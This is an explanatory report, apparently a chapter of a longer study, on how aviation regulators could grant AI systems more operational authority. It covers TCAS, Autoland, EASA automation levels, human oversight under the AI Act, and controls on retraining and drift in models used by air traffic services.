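| Progress | FAA accepted its certification plan in 2023; flew with nobody aboard that November | Current model first flew in December 2025 | Chinese type certificate in 2023; operators certified in March 2025 |
| Person on the ground | A remote pilot supervises the flight | A supervisor oversees several aircraft and can intervene | Staff at a control centre monitor flights and can intervene |
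| Main approach to automation | Conventional automation under existing certification rules | Decision software that follows set procedures | Preset routes |

At the end of 2025, neither American company had FAA approval to carry paying customers or their cargo without a pilot aboard. When the FAA accepts a certification plan, it agrees only on what the company must still prove. Anyone relying on these programmes as precedents should check their latest status with the regulator.

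None of the three depends on a neural network that has learned to fly. Wisk has stressed that its software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same decision. These companies have taken on the hard problem of removing the pilot, but have largely avoided having to assure a learned model, which is also hard. Their progress is therefore evidence about automation and remote supervision, but provides little evidence about whether AI could replace a first officer.

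Learned models are most useful for tasks that pilots do by sight, such as recognising a runway, which a model can do from a camera image. In 2020 Airbus demonstrated automatic take-offs and landings in an A350 using image recognition, with pilots aboard. An uncrewed aircraft also has to detect and avoid other aircraft that a pilot would normally watch for. Developers can use radar and conventional software for much of this. A learned vision system would need its own evidence for approval, even if the rest of the aircraft had already been approved.

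Cargo flights are a reasonable place to start because a crash would kill nobody aboard, though people on the ground and in other aircraft would still be at risk. Flying over thinly populated areas reduces the risk to people on the ground. Early operations could show how often communication links fail, how often supervisors intervene and how many aircraft each supervisor can manage.

Uncrewed cargo flights will take a long time to show airline-level safety. Suppose 50 uncrewed Caravans each fly 1,000 hours in a year without an accident. By the 3/*n* rule, their true accident rate could still be as high as one in about 17,000 hours. A good first year would justify more cargo flights of the same kind, but not airliners without pilots on board.

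## Extending an AI system's authority step by step

The companies building uncrewed aircraft do not yet have a long record to show regulators, but three older kinds of system can already overrule or replace a person. In an airliner, pilots must follow a collision-avoidance instruction even when a controller has ordered the opposite. In some fighters, software takes the controls from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. In a growing number of small aircraft, an emergency system can choose an airport and land there without help from anyone aboard. All three use logic specified by engineers rather than models trained on data, but they show what has persuaded regulators and pilots to give up authority.

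### Machines that already overrule people

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio about once a second. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, height and closing speed, and from these the time left before the two aircraft pass. At cruising height, it warns the crew up to 48 seconds before the closest point and issues an instruction to climb or descend at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that their instructions are in opposite directions.

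In the 2002 Überlingen collision, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead of TCAS. The two conflicting instructions came seven seconds apart, less than 45 seconds before the collision. The controller's screen did not show TCAS's instructions, and he repeated his own. German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no clear guidance on which instruction to follow.

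Regulators had received a warning 17 months earlier. In January 2001, a Japan Airlines captain followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb. His Boeing 747 narrowly missed another of the airline's jets, and the violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people. ICAO did not state explicitly until 2003 that TCAS commands take priority over controllers' instructions.

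TCAS gained authority gradually. US airliners had to carry it from the end of 1993. Ten years later, its instructions took clear priority over a controller's. Since 2009, Airbus has offered an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot disconnects it. After the Überlingen collision, engineers also improved the logic that reverses an instruction when the other aircraft moves the wrong way. No two airliners are known to have collided when both crews followed their TCAS instructions. But TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is not transmitting. In 2006, a business jet hit a Boeing 737 over Brazil, and all 154 people on the 737 died. The jet's transponder had stopped transmitting, and its crew had not noticed the small message on their displays that indicated this.

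Fighter pilots have even less time. They can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become so absorbed in a target that they fly into the ground. The US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system continually compares the path of a last-moment recovery with a stored map of the terrain. When that path is about to touch the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. Its designers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. A system that pulled up unnecessarily could injure a pilot or cause a collision with another aircraft in formation, and pilots would soon switch it off.

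In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn, and his F-16 entered a steep dive at supersonic speed. The automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and he survived. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Each case is convincing because the recorded flight path shows where the aircraft was heading.

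### An emergency landing with two healthy pilots aboard

Garmin, a US avionics manufacturer, won its first approval for Autoland in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it (Daleo, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, 2026). They include more than 15 models, from piston aircraft to twin-engine jets (Walsh, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, 2026). A passenger can start the system with a button, and it can start itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot appears incapacitated. Autoland then picks an airport based on weather, terrain and runway, flies there, broadcasts its intentions and lands.

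Autoland's only recorded use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025, differed from the scenario most buyers have in mind. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, the operator said in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), and steered the plane toward an airport near Denver.

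The pilots could have switched Autoland off. According to the operator's statement in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, they left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why cabin pressure had failed. The system is also all-or-nothing, according to the statement, so the crew could not use part of it and do the rest themselves. They monitored it, ready to take over, until the plane landed safely.

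Meanwhile, Autoland was falsely reporting to controllers by radio that the pilot was incapacitated. The FAA reported that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, and ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) repeated the system's false report before correcting it. The error did no harm here because controllers would have cleared the way anyway. In a system with wider duties, a false report about the crew, stated as fact, could lead a controller to make a bad decision.

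One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any failure rate, so confidence in Autoland still comes mainly from the tests done for its approval. The flight does show that the whole sequence can work in bad weather, outside a demonstration. It also shows that a system can be useful even if its domain is narrow. ABC News noted that Garmin warns on its website that Autoland does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, runs out of fuel or has jammed controls.

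### What made the authority acceptable

| | TCAS | F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Climb, descend or level off | When to roll upright and pull up | Where to land and how to get there |
| Time available | Up to about 35 seconds | A second or two | About 20 minutes on its first emergency flight |
| Likely result if nobody acts | Possible collision | Crash | Crash, if the only pilot is incapacitated |
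| Can the pilot overrule it? | Physically yes, but the rules require compliance unless it would be unsafe | Yes | Yes |

Each task is narrow enough for engineers to test thoroughly. TCAS's developers could run its logic through millions of simulated encounters because an encounter involves few variables and lasts less than a minute. Pilots also accept the first two systems partly because there is so little time to act. That reason doesn't apply to Autoland, which was still 19 minutes from landing when it made one of its broadcasts. But a sole pilot who has collapsed can't use that time, and the passengers probably can't fly.

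The poor alternative seems to be the main reason an emergency system can be given authority to land an aircraft. If such a system landed safely nine times in ten, it would save most of the people who would otherwise die after a lone pilot's collapse. An airline that used the same system for routine landings would have a catastrophe within hours. An emergency system only has to do better than an aircraft nobody is flying, provided it rarely activates without cause. Autoland's record on needless activation is encouraging, since only one activation has been recorded across thousands of aircraft.

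An AI that kept ordinary traffic separated would have few of these advantages. Its task would be broad, it would usually have minutes to consult someone, and it would replace a controller who already does the job well. Its logic would also be harder to test if it had learned from data. These precedents therefore support giving AI authority in rare emergencies more than they support giving it control of a sector.

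### Conditions for the next step

Anyone proposing to give an AI system authority beyond assistance could use the six conditions below. Regulators have proposed parts of them, and the rest is inference from the accidents, experiments and precedents described so far.

| Condition | What the applicant would have to show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded domain | Where the AI may operate, and that it detects the boundary in time | In EASA's guidance and proposed rules; "in time" is inferred |
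| Equivalent safety | The whole operation is at least as safe as today's | EASA's general principle; the comparison with present staff is inferred |
| A fallback that needs no absent person | Traffic stays safe until somebody is able to take over | Inferred |
| Monitoring in service | Falling accuracy and unusual behaviour come to light early | In EASA's guidance |
| Named responsibility | A person or company answers for each automated decision | EASA poses the question; the FAA rules out the AI itself |
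| Withdrawal of authority | The provider can return to the earlier arrangement, at the traffic level it has allowed | SESAR plans a return to lower automation; proof at full traffic is inferred |

An applicant should derive the domain from the system's job rather than from the available data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) sets out one method, using collision avoidance as the example. The developer first describes how people will use the system and the conditions it will meet, then breaks the system's work into functions, and only then defines the conditions that the learned component must handle. The Brazilian collision shows why the system also has to give an unmistakable alert when it has left its domain.

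EASA advises authorities to ask how a provider will monitor for degraded performance, data drift, cyber threats and misuse. Accident counts would reveal such problems far too late. A provider could instead track how often the AI's predictions are wrong, how often the backup steps in and how close aircraft get to each other before it does.

Responsibility is less settled. EASA lists who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation as a question for authorities, but doesn't answer it. SESAR expects "humans and automation" to share responsibility for safety. That may describe the work well, but software can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so a contract or rule still has to specify who is responsible. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that, for air taxis, aviation has to define the authority under which the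 machine operates as well as certify it.

Authority also has to be easy to withdraw, because a provider may discover a fault years after approval. If the earlier procedures, staff and equipment have gone by then, the provider will be under pressure to keep using a system it no longer trusts. (A retrained model raises the same issue, since authority earned by one version may not suit the next.)

### A sector with 15 aircraft, or 25

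An example with invented figures shows why withdrawal is difficult. A controller can handle 15 aircraft in a sector, and a provider wants to let an AI handle 25. Each aircraft takes 15 minutes to cross, so 60 enter per hour now and 100 would enter with the AI. Each aircraft needs 30 seconds of routine work. With 15 aircraft, the sector has 8 conflicts an hour, each needing two minutes of the controller's time.

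Conflicts grow faster than traffic because they involve pairs of aircraft. Among *N* aircraft there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 aircraft form 105 pairs and 25 form 300. If conflicts rise in proportion to the number of pairs, this two-thirds increase in traffic produces nearly three times as many conflicts.

| Aircraft in the sector | Conflicts per hour | Routine work per hour | Conflict work per hour | Total manual work per hour |
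|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 30 minutes | 16 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 18 | 12 | 36 minutes | 23 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 20 | 14 | 40 minutes | 29 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 25 | 23 | 50 minutes | 46 minutes | 96 minutes |

At 25 aircraft, the controller would have 96 minutes of work in every hour. Better training might reduce that, but it couldn't cut it by a third. The workload would be even higher than the table shows in the first minutes, because the controller would start without knowing the traffic. At 5 seconds per aircraft, finding all 25 and reading their heights and routes would take about two minutes, and a new conflict would arise every two and a half minutes.

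The provider could stop more aircraft from entering and wait for the traffic to thin out. If aircraft are spread evenly through the sector and keep leaving at the usual rate, the time needed to return to a manageable number is

*T* = *d* + *c*(1 − *M*/*N*)

where *d* is the time it takes to stop new arrivals, *c* is the crossing time, *M* is the number a controller can handle and *N* is the number present when the AI fails. With 5 minutes to stop arrivals, *T* is 5 + 15 × (1 − 15/25), or 11 minutes. Starting from 20 aircraft it is just under 9 minutes, and from 18 it is 7.5. Much of the time goes on stopping arrivals, so a faster way to close the sector would help about as much as a lower traffic limit.

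Something other than the controller has to keep all the aircraft apart for those 11 minutes, and for longer if a storm blocks the exits. A simple, independent backup like TSAFE in Erzberger's concept could do this, and it should also close the sector automatically. TCAS would still be there, but it is a last resort for individual encounters and can't organise a crowded sector. The AI could reduce the backup's work by issuing only clearances that stay safe without a further instruction, as NATS teaches its trainees to do. But keeping every clearance safe for 11 minutes would use up some of the extra capacity.

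A second controller could take half the aircraft, leaving each with a manageable load of about 12 or 13, but only if that controller were already on duty, knew the traffic and could open the new position within a minute or two. A provider that kept somebody ready for this would lose much of its staff savings.

These takeovers might not be rare either. Suppose a provider runs 30 sectors for 5,000 hours a year each, and the AI fails once every 10,000 hours. That is 15 failures a year. If the sectors share the same software, several could fail together, and the neighbouring sectors that were supposed to hold the excess traffic would also be turning aircraft away.

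A cautious provider would therefore let the AI make decisions at 15 aircraft first. The provider would gain no capacity but would learn how often the AI fails while a controller could still plausibly take over. It could then raise the limit by one or two aircraft at a time. Before each increase, it would switch off the AI in a simulator at the proposed limit, without warning the controllers, and check that the traffic stayed safe for the whole of *T*. Above about 18 aircraft, the controller has no spare time in the hour, and the safety case has to depend on the backup.

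### Level 3 and human oversight in European law

EASA discusses this much authority in most detail in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026. EASA describes Level 3 as covering new kinds of operation in which the human user may be present remotely or not at all. Neither this draft nor the agency's proposed rules, which stop at Level 2, gives applicants a routine way to get a Level 3 system approved.

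According to a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the AI has full authority throughout Level 3, with a person on call at 3A and nobody at 3B. EASA proposes two forms of oversight. In "remote oversight", a person intervenes only after an alert from the system. In "delegated oversight", an independent operational oversight system monitors in place of a person. Applicants should check these details against EASA's text.

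The 25-aircraft sector would nominally be Level 3A because a controller would be available. But the controller could not handle the traffic until it had thinned out, so for the first 11 minutes the sector would depend on automatic protection, as a 3B sector would. A regulator should therefore ask for 3B's safeguards wherever traffic exceeds what the available people can handle, whatever level the applicant claims.

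Both forms of oversight are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, according to the blog post. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

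Remote oversight fits that wording if the person has enough time and information to intervene. Delegated oversight fits it less easily, since an oversight system is not a natural person. EASA could argue that the requirements apply to aviation through rules that must take Article 14 into account, which gives the agency some room to adapt them. It could also argue that people would still design the oversight system and could monitor its results. Soudain's 2024 slides suggest that EASA thought 3B could be compatible with the Act, because they describe only a further level of autonomous AI as dependent on Article 14.

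Soudain also told Aviation Week, in *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, that full oversight of the design phase is mandatory at every level and that no system would fully escape human oversight. Oversight of the design phase is a different safeguard from the oversight "in use" that Article 14 describes. Until the Commission adopts aviation rules for Level 3, a company planning a 3B system faces a legal risk as well as a technical one.

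Stopping safely is also harder in the air than in a factory. An operator can cut the power to a robot, but if an AI system directing 25 airliners is switched off, they keep moving at eight miles a minute. A sector is in a safe state only when every aircraft has a conflict-free path and a person or an independent system can give the next instruction, so few controllers would accept a stop button that didn't ensure both.

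### SESAR's dates

SESAR has set target dates for automation in European air traffic management. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* uses its own numbering, so its "Level 2" differs from EASA's.

| SESAR level | The controller's role | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works much as today, with early AI tools for some tasks | 2030 |
| 1 | "Enhanced decision-maker": chooses from the feasible options the system displays | No separate date |
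| 2 | "Director": checks and improves the system's best solution, and has the final say | 2035 |
| 3 | "Supervisor": chooses which aircraft or tasks to give to the system, and can override it | No separate date |
| 4 | "Safeguarder": watches over a system that runs autonomously within set limits | 2045, for certain phases of flight |

SESAR's Level 2 is close to EASA's 1B, because the person still approves the solution. SESAR's Level 4 is closer to 3A. SESAR also expects that by 2045 most routine messages will pass between machines and voice will no longer be the main means of communication. Controllers would qualify to operate the system rather than to work particular sectors, so a provider could move them to wherever it was short of staff. They would also know less about the local traffic they might have to take over.

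Under the plan, a Level 4 system that detects it may leave its design limits suggests returning to Level 3 or lower. In the sector example, if traffic has grown to suit Level 4, the people at Level 3 may be unable to handle it. The system therefore has to predict the problem early enough for flow managers to reduce the traffic before the return.

These dates are goals for developers, and no regulator has promised approval by then. SESAR expects complex tasks to need AI but notes that simple ones can reach high levels of automation without it. A provider could meet part of the 2045 target with conventional software, which would be easier to certify. The most demanding change comes between 2035 and 2045, when controllers would go from approving every solution to monitoring a system that acts without their approval. The written milestones include no date for Level 3, where providers would collect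 most of the evidence for Level 4.

### Losing skills on the way, or lives by waiting

Extending an AI system's authority step by step could weaken the skills of the controllers who remain its fallback, because they practise less at each step. By the time the AI is ready for full authority, or turns out never to be ready, few of them may be able to run a busy sector by hand. The European Cockpit Association's warning in Halldale against granting AI operational authority refers to "the current level of technological maturity", so the association could accept more authority later, but its members might have less practice by then.

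The loss of manual skill could stay hidden for a long time. Suppose heavy automation begins in 2035, controllers work for 35 years and their ages are evenly spread. Then 29% of those working in 2045 would have qualified under heavy automation, rising to 57% by 2055. Controllers who had learned to control traffic by hand would therefore handle most early failures, and their good recoveries would make the fallback look sound. A provider should test recently qualified controllers separately instead of relying on the average for all controllers.

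Nobody has measured this decline over a whole career in air traffic control. The evidence on pilots' thinking skills and on slow responses to automation failures makes it plausible, and regular manual practice may slow it. The objection is strongest in the middle of the sequence, where the AI does most of the work but a person must still take over when it fails. It is weaker for a system with complete authority over a narrow task and its own automatic fallback, because the rest of the job remains manual. SESAR's Level 3 could work this way if controllers gave the AI a few suitable aircraft and kept enough difficult ones to stay in practice.

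Supporters of faster change reply that people also die because of delays. The Air Force tested automatic ground-collision avoidance on F-16s in the 1990s but equipped its fleet much later, and in the meantime pilots died in crashes of the kind the system prevents. Clarifying TCAS's authority earlier might have saved the 71 people who died at Überlingen. EASA accepts that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, including in ways that conventional methods could not.

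How much harm a delay does depends on how safe the present operation is. Suppose controllers in a region handle 20 million flight hours a year, and air traffic management causes accidents at the maximum rate in EUROCONTROL's older requirement, 1.55 per 100 million hours, or 0.31 accidents a year in that region. If an AI would halve the rate, delaying it for five years would fail to prevent about 0.8 accidents. If it would double the rate, adopting it five years too early would add about 1.6. On these figures, early adoption is the better choice only if the AI is at least twice as likely to halve the risk as to double it. A small trial that the provider can stop makes early adoption less risky, since it limits the harm and produces evidence about whether the AI raises or lowers the accident rate.

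EASA may soon give some weight to the harm caused by delaying systems that improve safety. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 would let a system with a demonstrated "net safety benefit" meet an assurance level one step lower than usual. An EASA board would decide each case, the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and no system could go below a fixed minimum. Certification has traditionally counted the harm a system might do and ignored the accidents it might prevent, and the proposal corrects that imbalance. But a lower assurance level also means less evidence that the system works as claimed, so the benefit would have to be shown with independent data, such as data from a long shadow trial.

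Small aircraft with one pilot have the most to gain from faster approval. A passenger whose pilot collapses has almost no other protection, so a system like Autoland can save lives even if it sometimes fails. It also doesn't reduce the pilot's practice, because the pilot flies as usual until the emergency.

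## Controlling changes to an AI system after approval

An AI system rarely stays suitable for long after its approval. Airlines buy new aircraft, providers redraw departure routes, and developers find faults to correct. Any of these can justify a new version, which needs its own evidence. A system that changes itself while in use needs new evidence continually.

### Four ways a model can change

The climb predictor described earlier forecasts an aircraft's height two minutes ahead so that a conflict tool can warn a controller. Its provider could handle changes to the predictor in four ways.

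| Approach | What changes in service | What an assessor can examine beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | The exact model in use |
| Periodic offline retraining | Nothing, until the provider installs a new version | Each version before its release |
| Adaptation within fixed bounds | A few numbers, inside limits set at approval | The limits, and the rule for changing the numbers |
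| Unrestricted online learning | Potentially every weight | The learning process and any protection around it |

Fixed bounds limit how far a correction can change a forecast, whereas unrestricted online learning has no such limit. For example, the tool could compare the first minutes of each climb with its forecast and multiply later forecasts for that flight by a correction between 0.85 and 1.15. If it forecast a climb of 4,000 feet in two minutes, the correction could change that figure by at most 600 feet, and the safety assessment could allow for that amount in every such case. The correction would return to 1 for the next flight.

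A model with frozen weights can still respond to new conditions. If its inputs include the wind and the aircraft's recent rate of climb, its predictions change as those inputs change, and engineers can test that response in advance. Better inputs may be enough to meet some of the needs that people cite as reasons for letting a model learn in service.

The FAA calls the first two approaches learned AI, which is "static in the operating environment", and the other two learning AI, which is "dynamic". It avoids the terms "offline" and "online" because readers might think they refer to an internet connection. The second issue of EASA's concept paper uses both terms. In offline learning, the model is frozen at the end of development. In online learning, "the ML model parameters are updated continuously based on data acquired during operation".

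The difference between these definitions could matter for newer tools. Suppose an assistant built on a language model has fixed weights but saves notes from each shift and uses them in the next. Under EASA's definition it is not learning online, because its parameters don't change. But its behaviour adapts in operation, which is how the FAA identifies learning AI. An applicant should treat the stored notes as part of the system and explain who controls changes to them.

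### Why approval belongs to one version

An authority approves one model on specified hardware, with specified input processing, procedures and operating conditions. If any of these changes, some of the evidence behind the approval may no longer apply.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of changing a system without fully documenting the change for the regulator. During development, Boeing raised how far its flight-control software could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not, and they were assessing a version that could move the tail less than the one that entered service.

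With online learning, the system in use would differ by design from the one that was assessed. Suppose 1,000 aircraft carry the same learning system, and each copy updates itself after every two-hour flight. By the 3/*n* rule, two hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1.5 per hour, and the update then produces a different model. The fleet would soon contain 1,000 different models, so a good record on one aircraft would be weak evidence about another. After an incident, investigators would need the exact weights in use at the time.

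A developer could reply that the learning process is what should be tested, since the whole fleet shares it. Two million hours of safe updating would be some evidence that the process is safe. But the next update depends on data that nobody has seen yet, and past updates may have been safe only because past data were ordinary.

The FAA says that because it is "not possible to qualify each version" of a learning system, the developer has to assure the learning itself or build protection into the operating environment. It warns that such a system could get worse as it adapts, or learn something inaccurate that does not apply elsewhere.

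### Guidance and proposals on learning in service

No aviation regulator has published a routine way to approve online learning. In its July 2024 roadmap, the FAA calls assurance methods for learning AI "a lower priority" and expects them to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. The FAA thinks shared international methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. Learning systems may also need new regulations, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. The roadmap does not prohibit learning systems, but an applicant with one would have to develop the approval method along with the product.

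EASA's position is spread over three documents, none of which is binding law by itself:

| Document | Status | Treatment of online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 (March 2024) | Guidance, which EASA can apply to a project through special conditions | Outside its scope |
| NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed specifications | Outside its scope, according to the blog 120magl |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance | Not among the additions EASA announced |

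In Issue 2, EASA says the guidelines cover offline learning, where the model is "frozen" at the time of approval, "but not online learning processes". An applicant proposing online learning therefore has no objectives to meet, which in practice is close to a refusal, although EASA could still consider a special case.

NPA 2025-07 may eventually have a greater effect. If the final specifications keep the exclusion that 120magl describes, a company could not use them to show that an online-learning system complies.

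EASA has added reinforcement learning to the scope of the draft third issue of its concept paper, but that would not by itself allow an agent to keep experimenting with live traffic. An agent can do all its trial and error before approval. Bluebird's two-aircraft agent, for example, learned in simulation, and its developers could freeze it before anyone used it.

### How existing rules handle a change

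The existing binding rules on changes also apply to AI. European and US rules class a change to an aircraft as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. In Europe, an approved design company can usually approve its own minor changes, while major ones normally go to EASA. The FAA also allows a simpler procedure for minor changes. The FAA says that an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate would have to go through certification again if AI were added to it for the first time.

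When engineers modify conventional software, they trace which requirements, code and tests the change affects, and repeat the relevant work. Retraining a neural network can shift every weight, so even if the updated file is small, engineers cannot assume that any part of the network's behaviour is unaffected. Until someone finds a reliable way to limit the effects of retraining, the sensible default is to repeat all the model's tests.

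Aviation has a precedent for frequent updates. Airlines load new navigation databases every 28 days, in step with the international publication cycle, without recertifying the aircraft each time. Regulators instead approve or accept the supplier's process for handling the data. A supplier can check each runway position or radio frequency in the database against its published source, but a neural network's weights have no such source, so the provider has to judge new weights by how the network performs.

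Air traffic systems follow a different procedure under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which treats hardware, software, procedures and people as one "functional system". The provider manages changes to all of them together and notifies the competent authority of a planned change. In deciding whether to review the change, the authority considers how severe the consequences could be and whether the safety argument is likely to be complex or unfamiliar. If it reviews the change, the provider must wait for approval. The safety arguments for the first few retrained models would probably be unfamiliar.

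A provider of air traffic services must complete a safety assessment for the change. Other providers, such as those that supply communications or surveillance data, complete a safety support assessment. EASA explains that these other providers must show that their service will behave as specified and continue to do so. Showing that it will continue to do so would be very hard for a model that keeps learning from new data while in use.

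Since 2023, European rules have also covered the approval of ground equipment and the companies that design it. An update to a conflict tool could therefore involve the manufacturer's approval as well as the provider's change procedure. EASA lists all these regulations in its plan for AI rulemaking, so the details may change. The UK has its own version of Regulation 2017/373. In the US, the FAA's air traffic organisation assesses changes to its own systems, and a separate FAA office oversees its safety work.

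### Whether Articles 15(4) and 43(4) of the AI Act apply

The AI Act allows high-risk systems to continue learning in service. Under Article 15(4), their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

Suppose a conflict tool warns a controller about two aircraft, the controller turns one of them, and they pass safely. The radar record shows an encounter that ended without a loss of separation. A model trained on such records without the controllers' instructions could learn to classify these encounters as harmless and stop warning about them. The more often controllers acted on its warnings, the more misleading examples the records would contain.

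Article 108 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to take Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Article 15, into account in aviation rules. Article 15(4) therefore affects aviation indirectly, through rules that are not yet final. The Commission must consider it, but does not have to permit online learning in aircraft just because the Act permits it elsewhere.

Article 43(4) concerns approval. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, however, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This would suit a company that wanted to update a model often, but Article 43 is in Section 5 of the chapter, so Article 108 does not carry it into aviation law. An applicant cannot use it to bypass aviation's own procedures for changes. (The 2026 amendments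 to the Act are a reason to check the current text before relying on either article.)

Aviation regulators could borrow an approach from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets medical device manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan" for AI software. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

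For the climb predictor, a plan could allow retraining on data from recent flights if the network's structure, inputs and operational design domain stayed the same and the new version passed tests agreed in advance. Any other change would need a full application. Such a plan seems reasonable for offline retraining, because people would still examine each version before its release. It is much less convincing for a model that updates itself, because the tests would have to run automatically and nobody would look at unexpected results.

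### Noticing drift and retraining the model

If the provider chooses periodic retraining, it first has to notice that the model is going out of date, which engineers call drift. The traffic may change, as when an airline introduces a new aircraft type. Or the same inputs may start to lead to different results, for example because an airline tells its pilots to climb more slowly to save fuel. This second kind of drift is harder to spot because every input looks normal.

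EASA distinguishes outliers, which fall outside the stated operational design domain, from "novelties", which appear to fall inside it only because the developers left out a relevant variable. For example, if the developers defined the domain by aircraft type but ignored engine version, a familiar type with new engines would pass every domain check but could climb differently from any aircraft in the training data.

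The most direct way to find drift is to compare predictions with what happened. This is easy for climbs, because the aircraft's true height is known two minutes later. Suppose the share of poor predictions doubles from 1% to 2%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the change while keeping false alarms rare, the provider needs about 2,300 predictions, which takes 46 hours at 50 an hour. But if the problem affects only one aircraft type that accounts for 2% of the traffic, collecting 2,300 predictions for that type takes more than three months of continuous operation. Because drift in uncommon cases can go undetected for a long time, the provider should also ask airlines in advance about new aircraft and procedures.

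Engineers next have to collect data that represent the new conditions. They have to exclude or label climbs that a controller interrupted, to avoid the feedback problem. They also have to protect the data from tampering. EASA lists "data set poisoning", in which an attacker alters training or test data, among the threats that organisations should consider. Frequent retraining gives an attacker more opportunities to do this.

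Training only on recent flights is risky because a neural network can lose earlier abilities while it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same weights to make predictions for old and new aircraft types, so training on a new type can worsen its predictions for an old one. Engineers usually reduce the problem by mixing old and new examples, but they have to test whether that worked. They can also retrain several times with slightly different samples. If the resulting models disagree widely, the learning algorithm is unstable, and the version that scored best may not deserve much confidence.

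### A better average can hide new failures

The provider now compares the two versions of its conflict tool on 10,000 simulated conflicts, all of which the tool should highlight. The old model misses 200 and the new one misses 100, so the update halves the overall failure rate from 2% to 1%. But 60 of the conflicts that the new model misses are ones that the old model caught.

| | New model catches it | New model misses it | Total |
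|---|---|---|---|
| Old model caught it | 9,740 | 60 | 9,800 |
| Old model missed it | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

The update corrects 160 failures and introduces 60. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the new model is better on this set of encounters. It may still be less safe if, for example, the 160 corrected failures were minor infringements, with aircraft passing 4.5 nautical miles apart, and the 60 new ones are near-collisions. With these counts, the update does more harm than good if a new failure is on average more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a corrected one.

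The new failures may also be concentrated. Suppose all 60 come from the 300 test encounters on one departure route, where the old model missed none. The new model then misses one conflict in five on that route, but this is hard to see in the average because the route supplies only 3% of the test. If the route later accounted for 10% of conflicts, and both models performed the same as before on every route, the new model would do worse overall than the old one, missing 2.4% of conflicts compared with 1.9%.

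Controllers who have learned where the old tool is unreliable may check those cases themselves, but they have no habit of checking the 60 conflicts that the old tool caught and the new one misses. A new failure can therefore be more dangerous than an old one, even when the conflict geometry is identical.

Besides the overall score, an assessor should ask for results by route, aircraft type, weather and severity, with a minimum standard for each. The developer should set these standards before seeing the results and explain every serious new failure. Results for small groups need caution because even if the new model catches all 300 conflicts on a route, its true failure rate there could be as high as 1% under the 3/*n* rule.

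Developers will want to add the 60 failures to the training data and retrain the model. This is a good way to improve it, but those encounters are then no longer a fair test, so the final comparison needs new ones.

The provider could also run both models and highlight a conflict if either one detects it. The tool would then miss only the 40 conflicts that neither model detects. But it would probably raise more false alarms, and the provider would have to maintain evidence for two models. A simpler temporary solution is to keep the old model on the affected route, provided controllers can always tell which version they are using.

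### Release and rollback

Before releasing a change, the provider decides how its change rules apply, updates the safety assessment and sends any information the authority needs for its decision. The evidence should identify the exact model, training data, software and hardware, so that nobody can accidentally install a version other than the one that passed.

Running the new version in shadow mode alongside the old one can reveal problems that the test set missed. Engineers can concentrate on cases where the two versions disagree. If the system makes 50 predictions an hour and the versions disagree on 1% of them, engineers have a manageable 12 cases a day to examine.

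The provider can then release the new version in one sector first, so that a fault does not affect every sector at once. Controllers need to know what has changed, particularly if a familiar weakness has disappeared or a new one has appeared.

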